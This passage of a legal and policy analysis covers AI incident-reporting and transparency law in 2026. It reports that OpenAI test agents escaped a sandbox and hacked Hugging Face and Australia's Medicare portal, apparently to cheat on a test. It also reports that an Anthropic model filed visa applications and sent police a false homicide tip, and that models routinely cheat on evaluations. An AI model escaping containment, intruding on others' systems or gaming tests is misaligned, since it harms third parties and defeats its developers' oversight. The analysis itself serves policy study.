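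A win for xAI might likewise depend on features of AB 2013 that a safety law lacks. California's frontier safety law, SB 53, and New York's similar RAISE Act both exempt trade secrets. Hattingh expects them to be safer from a takings claim because of this exemption and because preventing mass deaths is a stronger public interest than helping people choose a chatbot. But the exemption limits what the public can learn from such laws. The most useful safety methods are often trade secrets, so an order to share safety methods with competitors could not include the exemption and would face the same takings objection as AB 2013.

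The speech claim is the bigger threat to safety laws because it does not depend on whether the disclosed information is secret. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could also affect SB 53. If the Ninth Circuit limited commercial speech to advertising, requirements to publish most safety reports would face strict scrutiny even if the reports revealed nothing a competitor could use.

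The Supreme Court may change the rules. On 22 June 2026 it asked the federal government whether it should hear the drug companies' appeal, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. Morgan (2026), who works for a legal group that litigates for free markets, writes in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that the Court does this for only about a dozen petitions a term. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026) lists two questions in the petition. The first is whether intermediate scrutiny is the right test for laws that give buyers information about products. The second is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect the law to protect their trade secrets. If the Court held that they cannot, AI developers' claims to compensation would weaken as governments regulated AI more heavily.

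## The Hugging Face breach and the laws on frontier AI safety

Besides its training-data law, California has passed a law about the catastrophes a model might cause, as have New York and Illinois. The European Union's AI Act covers similar risks. A break-in in July 2026 is a good test of these laws because a developer's own models attacked another company, yet the developer may have had no legal duty to report it.

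### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable unreleased model. The agents worked in an isolated environment without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and nobody seems to have told them to break in.

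On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had detected an intrusion that week by an autonomous AI agent system. The intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but it was still checking whether the intruder had accessed customers' data. On 20 July, when the public still didn't know whose agent it was, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as one of the first documented cases of its kind.

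OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. By the end of the month it had found more affected organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

It is less clear when OpenAI found out. A second-hand account, the forum post *OpenAI's rogue AI agents hacked a private company*, dates the first escape attempt to 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July. It says OpenAI "supposedly" noticed only when the FBI called on 18 or 19 July. If so, the company's own monitoring missed the agents for more than a week.

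Later that month, Arnold and Llerena listed many open questions, including how and when OpenAI detected the breach, how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions pushed the agents towards cheating, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. Other developers need these answers because their own test environments may fail too if OpenAI's was well built. If it was badly built, the main lesson is about OpenAI's carelessness.

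Similar events followed elsewhere. On 3 August the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI about 19 events, some of which went beyond the scope of the test, in a cyber evaluation that had started on 25 July. OpenAI later disclosed that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved another company's models.

### Three state laws with one template

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first of the three laws, and New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions and structure, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. All three cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

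A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework covers *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

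When a large frontier developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. An assessment prompted by the Hugging Face breach would belong in this summary, but a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The framework partly closes this gap, because it must describe how the developer assesses internal risks, and the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow it.

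Finally, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 (final version) | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
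| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

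If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They also let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

Only California's law was in force when the breach happened. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes how the March amendment brought New York's law closer to California's. New York originally passed an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, but negotiators dropped it after heavy lobbying by the industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

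The fines are small. Only large developers can face them, so a $1 million fine is always less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue. Bad publicity from a lawsuit by the attorney general may deter a developer more.

California's whistleblower section protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. They can report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. These protections don't cover an employee who tells a journalist or warns a company attacked by the developer's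 model.

Illinois has a similar section and also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the act. New York employees have to rely on their state's general whistleblower law.

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, with four categories. Three of them require actual harm.

One covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it results in death or injury. Nobody has reported a theft of OpenAI's weights or an injury from the breach. Another covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. OpenAI plausibly lost control of its agents, but there too nobody has reported an injury.

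The breach comes closer to fitting the category for harm from a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't appear to qualify. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which is the sort of conduct the definition describes. But the definition also requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and the known damage was far smaller.

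The remaining category does not require harm. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer has to report this only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The agents clearly subverted a control, since OpenAI had denied them internet access and they obtained it. Whether they used deception is harder to say. Arnold and Llerena note that the agents tried to complete the test with stolen information, but may just have been using every available means. Nothing public shows that the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Even if they passed off stolen answers as their own, that would be cheating on the test, while the law requires deception that helps the model get around the developer's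 controls.

The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking. But the test consisted of set tasks in a closed environment, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it was not designed to find out whether the agents would attack a real company.

Arnold and Llerena think that increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy, because the breach was so far from causing mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI could also argue that the breach only confirmed a known risk, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack. But Epoch AI also treats the model's choice to attack as very important, and a test of ability doesn't show whether a model will make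 that choice. The laws don't specify whether the risk must have increased since earlier models, as it appears to have done, or beyond what experts already expected.

OpenAI therefore had a respectable argument that it did not need to report the breach, as Arnold and Llerena conclude. The same would probably be true of the Medicare breach, which also caused no known injury. If the Hugging Face breach did have to be reported and OpenAI learned of it on 18 July, California's deadline would have been 2 August. OpenAI voluntarily announced the breach 12 days before that.

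A developer may not be able to tell whether its model was deceptive until it has finished investigating, but the state needs to know about the incident before then. American chemical law handles this better by requiring companies to report before they have determined whether the risk is real. In New York and Illinois, the reporting deadline starts to run once the company has a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, but that belief must still cover every element of a reportable incident.

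### Proposals for wider incident reporting

Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report to depend on how much the government or the public would learn about AI risk from a report. Developers would report unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or hacking abilities, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough on its own to require a report, but the duty would not depend on proving either. A regulator could adjust the categories as the technology changed.

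Arnold and Llerena also think incident reports should contain more information. California's reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could answer all of this about the Hugging Face breach in a paragraph and leave most of their questions unanswered. They propose that regulators set more detailed requirements and have the power to investigate questions that nobody anticipated. To limit the burden, a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and a full report later.

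The obvious objection is that there would be too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt were reportable, a state office could soon have a backlog like EPA's backlog of chemical notices. Arnold and Llerena also suggest periodic summaries of minor events, which would reduce the number of reports, but understanding the events would take just as much work.

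A duty to report unexpected behaviour also favours developers that predict bad behaviour. A developer whose framework said that agents would sometimes escape could argue that an escape was not unexpected. A simpler rule would require developers to report whenever a model gets into someone else's computer system without permission. Investigators can establish that this happened without determining what the model intended. The rule would cover both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches but exclude most cheating on tests.

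Wider reporting could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena's main answer is to set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by doing a poor assessment or none. They also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine some reports. This is sensible for routine findings, but anonymous reports would do little to help an official find out whether one developer keeps having the same accident.

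The reports also need to reach someone who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena criticise states for restricting what their agencies can share about companies' internal use of models, because the federal government usually leads on national security. California and Illinois expressly let officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but give no similar permission for summaries of internal risk assessments. New York's office can pass both to other government bodies.

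The public will see much less, because all three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Each state will instead publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If only one or two incidents occurred in a year, the report might contain almost no information about them.

### What developers can remove

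All three laws let a developer redact a document before publishing it where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years.

In California, nobody has the specific job of checking redactions. Developers don't have to send the state an unredacted framework, and the law has no procedure for challenging a trade-secret claim. The attorney general can sue over a document that breaks the rules and could probably demand the full version during the lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect an improper redaction.

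The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same basic rule, but it lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". The office might use this power to ask for unredacted frameworks, which the law does not mention.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an outside auditor must have access to the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The developer can make the auditor work on the developer's premises and forbid note-taking. The auditor checks compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the redaction rules, so it could object to an unjustified redaction.

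Illinois officials, however, receive only a redacted copy of the audit report. The law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, but it gives them no clear way to get one. The auditor may therefore know about a serious weakness that the redactions hide from the state.

These checks are weaker than those in some earlier proposals. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) reviews draft bills from four states. The New York, Illinois and Michigan drafts let the attorney general ask for an unredacted safety plan, but New York and Illinois left that power out of their final laws.

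Developers can redact the documents they publish, but presumably not the summaries of internal risk assessments that they submit confidentially to the state. Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, warns that developers often use other companies' data and tests under confidentiality agreements. A summary might reveal some of that information. This is a fair concern about detailed records, but the laws require only a summary, and the developer writing it can usually leave out a supplier's secrets without hiding the result.

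### Hattingh's two changes

Hattingh would stop developers from redacting a trade secret if the public needs the information to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact it for another reason, such as public safety. A law could also list information that always stays secret, such as model weights.

In Hattingh's example, a developer invents a very efficient safety test that competitors could copy if they knew its basic idea. Under current laws, the developer could redact the whole description. Readers would learn that the model had passed a test but could not judge whether the test was any good. Hattingh's limit would make the developer reveal enough for readers to judge the test.

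The other change is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer would get a hearing and could suggest another way to inform the public. It would then publish an updated version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals have a similar procedure and let members of the public petition for a review.

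The public-interest limit would weaken the exemption that helps protect these laws from constitutional takings claims. Hattingh argues that states should therefore act early. If developers spend years under laws that always let them redact trade secrets, they may acquire a reasonable expectation of secrecy. Early action would help more with secrets that developers have yet to create than with methods they have already paid for. California has already passed its law without the limit.

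A developer could also avoid the limit by describing its test so vaguely that it had nothing to redact. Hattingh says developers would still have considerable freedom over what to include in a safety plan and how to describe it, and presents this as a reason the burden would be acceptable. But that freedom would also allow such vagueness, so the limit would work only alongside a rule about how much detail a framework must contain.

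Martinez argues that developers already risk breaching confidentiality agreements if they redact too little and being fined if they redact too much. A vague public-interest test would add to that uncertainty, at least until regulators explained what "reasonably inform the public" meant.

The contest procedure is easier to defend because information that isn't really a trade secret isn't property, so a state that rejects a false claim owes no compensation. The procedure would cost money and require staff who understand AI testing, and the unredacted documents would need good security. But without it, a company can use a doubtful trade-secret claim to hide something merely embarrassing. Hattingh considers the public-interest limit more important, even without the procedure, because of its effect on expectations. A state worried about a takings lawsuit could reasonably adopt the procedure first.

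### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators much more access to a developer's records. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must test and secure these models, reduce their risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

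These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, it can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand the technical documentation providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For models with systemic risk, that documentation includes detailed descriptions of evaluations and their results, and of adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. If the documents aren't enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code.

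A provider that refuses, or gives misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

Trade secrecy is not a general excuse for withholding this material, but Article 78 requires officials to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, ask only for what is strictly necessary, and protect what they receive. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the United States could learn about AI incidents this way.

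The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives more detail on the Act's requirements, and companies can use it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter must give the AI Office an unredacted safety framework and a report on each model they release. They publish summaries of these documents where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

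The code also sets shorter deadlines than California's law for some incidents. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The Hugging Face breach fits these rules better than the American ones, because the code specifically mentions cyberattacks and doesn't require deception. But the Act itself defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to health or property, and the known damage may not have been severe enough to qualify. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market, so OpenAI's unreleased model was probably outside it. When OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, the Commission still had no power to fine it.

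### The research behind the reports

The American laws mostly require only summaries. If a developer's tests show that a model can help build a biological weapon, the developer must publish a summary of the result when it releases the model. It doesn't have to publish or submit the transcripts, the test questions or the failed versions of the test. Outside experts would have to rely on the developer's summary, much as readers of the journal article on Study 329 had to rely on the article.

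An employee could take the full results to California's attorney general. If the results show a serious catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, the company can't lawfully punish a covered employee for doing so. The employee could still face a trade secret claim, though. Martinez notes that the federal immunity for confidential disclosures to officials applies when someone is reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. An employee who reveals a dangerous finding that the company had no duty to report may not have that immunity.

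The European Commission can obtain the research itself but must keep the trade secrets confidential. The AI Act has no equivalent of the European Medicines Agency's routine publication of clinical reports. European regulators might therefore understand a model's dangers quite well while the hospitals and businesses that use it still depend on summaries.

None of these laws requires a developer to give a safety method to its competitors. Suppose OpenAI responded to the breach by inventing a much better way to contain agents during tests. American law might require OpenAI to describe the method in general terms in its framework, with any trade secrets removed, and the Commission could ask to see more. The other company whose models went beyond the scope of the British test would have no right to the method. OpenAI has said it will bring together other developers, independent evaluators and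 national AI institutes to improve testing practices, but it can choose how much of its research to share with them.

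## Government demands on AI developers, 2023 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois each passed a statute before demanding reports from AI developers. American presidents have tried to get safety information faster, by executive order or by asking for it. An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials. It can bind a private company only if Congress or the Constitution gives the president that power. In 1952, President Truman ordered officials to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because no statute allowed it.

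### Safety tests under a Korean War law

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to use it to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could be good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health.

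The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) gave the department 90 days to start. Companies had to report their training plans, who held their models' weights, and how they protected both from theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, this meant the results of any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself. Companies also had to describe what they had done to reduce these risks, so the order covered safety methods, at least in outline, as well as hazard findings.

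The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster counted if it could perform 10^20 operations a second, which is fast enough to train a reportable model in under 12 days.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the relevant companies on 26 January 2024. Ben Buchanan, the White House's AI adviser, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The order could not guarantee this, because it gave officials no power to stop a release and companies did not yet have to run any standard test. A company that had never tested whether its model could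 help with biological weapons had no result to report, a gap that also exists in American chemical law.

In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reporting permanent. Under the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email BIS every quarter about any qualifying training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions could cover any activities or risks that raised national security concerns, so BIS could probably have asked about incidents like those of 2026. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies would have to report and would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year doing so. That is about 330 hours each if all 15 reported, a small burden for companies of this size.

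All of these demands required companies to submit information to the government, not to publish it. The act forbids officials to disclose what companies submit in confidence unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. The maximum fine for wilfully refusing to answer is $10,000, which would not deter a frontier developer, but the act also allows up to a year in prison, which might deter its executives.

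### Was this a proper use of the act?

The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and mentions studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The bureau reasoned that arms manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to hack, and what an enemy might do with them.

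Opposition began before the first deadline. The tech lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists attacked the requirement, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the act inconsistent because he had not also used it to speed up environmental permits for chip production. That may be a fair political complaint, but it doesn't affect whether the order was legal.

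Critics objected on legal grounds that the Defense Production Act exists to keep the military supplied. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* records Representative Jay Obernolte telling Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that AI developers had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo conceded that AI is "not tanks and missiles" but grouped it with semiconductors, satellites and drones. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, a member from South Carolina called the order "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states who agreed. The member added that the new powers could continue indefinitely because AI is not a temporary emergency.

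The wording of Title VII favours BIS. The power to collect information doesn't depend on a war or an emergency, and BIS already surveys other industries under it. A single survey of a few AI companies closely resembles the industry studies Congress had in mind, but a permanent quarterly duty is harder to defend as a study. BIS's case was also weaker because the White House's public reason was the safety of ordinary users, while BIS's legal reason was mostly the needs of the defence industry. BIS did argue that the government must prepare for terrorists who use AI to make weapons, and the act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. The survey would probably have survived a lawsuit, but the permanent rule was less certain to.

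No court had to decide the question, because BIS had still not finalised the rule in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The statute stayed in place, but Congress has to keep renewing it, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the most recent extension ran only to September 2026. A reporting duty with this basis can therefore end if a new president revokes the order or Congress does not renew the statute.

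The Defense Production Act also lets the government force companies to do much more than report. In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Warren and Kim responded to reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the act against Anthropic unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms. The Institute for Law & AI thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I, the act's main power to compel companies to act. The reported threat lends some support to concerns about stretching the act to cover AI, although the power to require reports is in a separate part of the act from Title I. A new statute could let the government collect safety research without giving it any power to change the product.

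### Voluntary access and a nineteen-day shutdown

In an order signed on 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly set the period at 90 days, but the White House withdrew it on 21 May after Trump raised concerns about competition with China, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The final version keeps a classified review but rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

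Access to a model is different from access to the company's research on it. Government testers who have the model can run their own tests instead of trusting the company's choice of tests or its summary of the results. They can also find hazards that the company chose not to look for. But a month is a short time for testing, and the company's researchers may have studied the model for much longer, including versions without safeguards. Pre-release access also doesn't address incidents involving agents that a company runs internally, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

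Trump needed no statute to ask for this access because it is voluntary. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, which the Center for American Progress calls an unprecedented use of those controls. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then restricted the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that the companies were probably cooperating because resisting would hurt them more.

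This reading is plausible. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology and don't require its owner to disclose research. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nineteen days will think carefully before refusing a voluntary request. It also has little to challenge in court, since no one has ordered it to disclose anything. It could challenge an export control once one was imposed, but by then its product would already be off the market.

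### What the companies agreed to in September

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

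1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

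None of the four layers involves disclosure to the government or the public. The outside auditor reports to the company's board, whereas under the Illinois law state officials receive at least a redacted copy of the audit. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. On the same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The accord might still have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. It might act against a company that advertised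 its outside audit and then skipped it, but such a case would address only the false promise and would not create a duty to report incidents.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Ten days later the administration told the companies that reporting incidents was compulsory. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes what prompted this. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 temporary visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The model had used the public form on the department's website. A department official said that staff had processed none of them and nobody had hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

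Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, so it took perhaps two weeks to tell the State Department. By then the first application was about five months old. On 9 October the company also informed the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force replied with a public statement telling Anthropic to be fully transparent at once with the affected organisations and the public, and to help anyone who had been harmed. The statement also said that all companies in the industry "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the damage and prevent a recurrence. It described this notification and remediation process as "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation".

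Late that evening Anthropic published a report confirming several incidents, including the one in Philadelphia, without giving details about the other government agencies involved. Anthropic may have published sooner because of the demand, but it had already approached the government and may have been about to publish anyway.

The statement did not name a statute, set a deadline in days, mention a penalty or define an incident. A rule limited to break-ins would miss the visa applications, because anyone can fill in a public form. A broader rule could cover any unintended action by a model that affects someone outside the company, but it would produce many trivial reports unless it exempted minor errors, such as an agent emailing the wrong person.

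The statement offered no firmer legal basis than a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading companies, presumably the September accord. That accord was a weak basis because it was voluntary and its four layers did not include reporting to the government. The task force addressed all AI companies, but the accord could not bind those that had not signed it.

| Federal measure | What developers provide | Legal basis | Penalty for refusing |
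|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 order | Test results, security measures, training plans | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison |
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days' access to a model before release | Voluntary | None |
| September 2026 accord | Reports to their own boards | Voluntary | None |
| October 2026 statement | Immediate disclosure of incidents | None named | None named |

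The task force left these gaps open at its first official meeting on 15 October. It adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on the technology's risks, but did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a system through which companies would give early warning of hacks and other problems. This could supply the missing procedure, but a reporting system doesn't by itself oblige companies to use it.

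### Finding a legal basis

The administration could probably make part of its demand legally binding without Congress. If the Defense Production Act is in force, BIS could use Title VII again, although Republicans argued in 2023 and 2024 that this was illegal. The FTC can also order companies to answer written questions about their business, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders. In 2025 the agency used this power to question seven companies about companion chatbots. Such orders work well for finding out what has already happened, but a statute would be much better for requiring every developer to report each new incident within hours.

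A proper legal basis would protect the companies too. Under the Defense Production Act, an official who leaks a company's confidential answers commits a crime, and the company can point to a specific promise of secrecy. Monsanto's possible claim for compensation depended on a promise like that. An AI company that hands over research because officials say it is "not optional" has a weaker claim if the government later publishes it, since the government could argue that the company volunteered the research without any guarantee of secrecy.

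Suppose a developer called Juniper learns that its agent has filed false tax returns, and its account of the incident describes a secret method for monitoring agents. Under the 2024 draft rule, Juniper could submit the whole account and rely on the act's protection. Under the October statement, Juniper would have to guess what counts as an incident and whether "full transparency" includes the monitoring method. A cautious lawyer would tell it to report as little as possible. Officials would probably get more useful reports if they promised to keep safety methods secret.

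Informal demands are fast. Congress might take years to pass an incident law, and in the meantime a stern public statement takes almost no effort and may persuade companies that value good relations with the government. Those companies are also the most likely to report anyway. A developer that wanted to hide an incident could weigh the certain embarrassment of reporting it against an unspecified penalty for silence, and keep quiet. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies, but it is difficult to exert much power through an unwritten rule.

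### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia had less informal influence over OpenAI when the company's agent broke into the Medicare portal in June, because OpenAI is an American company and the Australian government did not know about the break-in. The company's email about it reached Services Australia 83 days later, on 10 September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

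Australia already had laws on reporting data breaches and cyberattacks. They generally put the duty on the organisation that holds the data or runs the system, because it is usually the first to know. In this case, the company whose software had broken in knew about it but the victim didn't. By November the government was planning a crackdown on AI in response, according to Information Age. The most useful change would be to require developers to tell an affected organisation directly and send a copy to a national cyber agency that monitors its inbox around the clock.

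If developers had been required to give notice within 72 hours, counted from 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, Services Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But 54 days of the 83-day delay had already passed by 12 August, and a reporting deadline could have shortened that part only if OpenAI had in fact discovered the breach earlier. To shorten it, Australia would have to require developers to monitor their agents and record what the agents do. This requirement is harder to enforce against a foreign company, though Australia could make it a condition of selling AI services there or to government agencies.

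### When the government keeps its rules secret

The US government demanded full transparency from Anthropic while keeping its own rules for testing models private. On 4 August, leading AI companies met officials at the White House to settle the voluntary framework that Trump's June order had called for. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government decided not to publish the framework, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen it.

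Federal agencies have been sued over the framework, amid allegations that the Trump administration could be using it to hide corruption and the manipulation of AI (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026)). No public evidence shows that it is, but secrecy makes such an allegation hard to disprove. In a letter of 9 September, a coalition urged Trump to release the framework, writing that it "must be public" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

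There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. Publishing the test questions could spoil the tests and show attackers which abilities the tests overlook. American public-records law lets agencies withhold properly classified information and companies' confidential business information, but it generally requires them to release whatever they can reasonably separate from it. The definition of a covered model or the deadline for a review is not a company's trade secret, and it would be hard to argue that publishing either would help an attacker.

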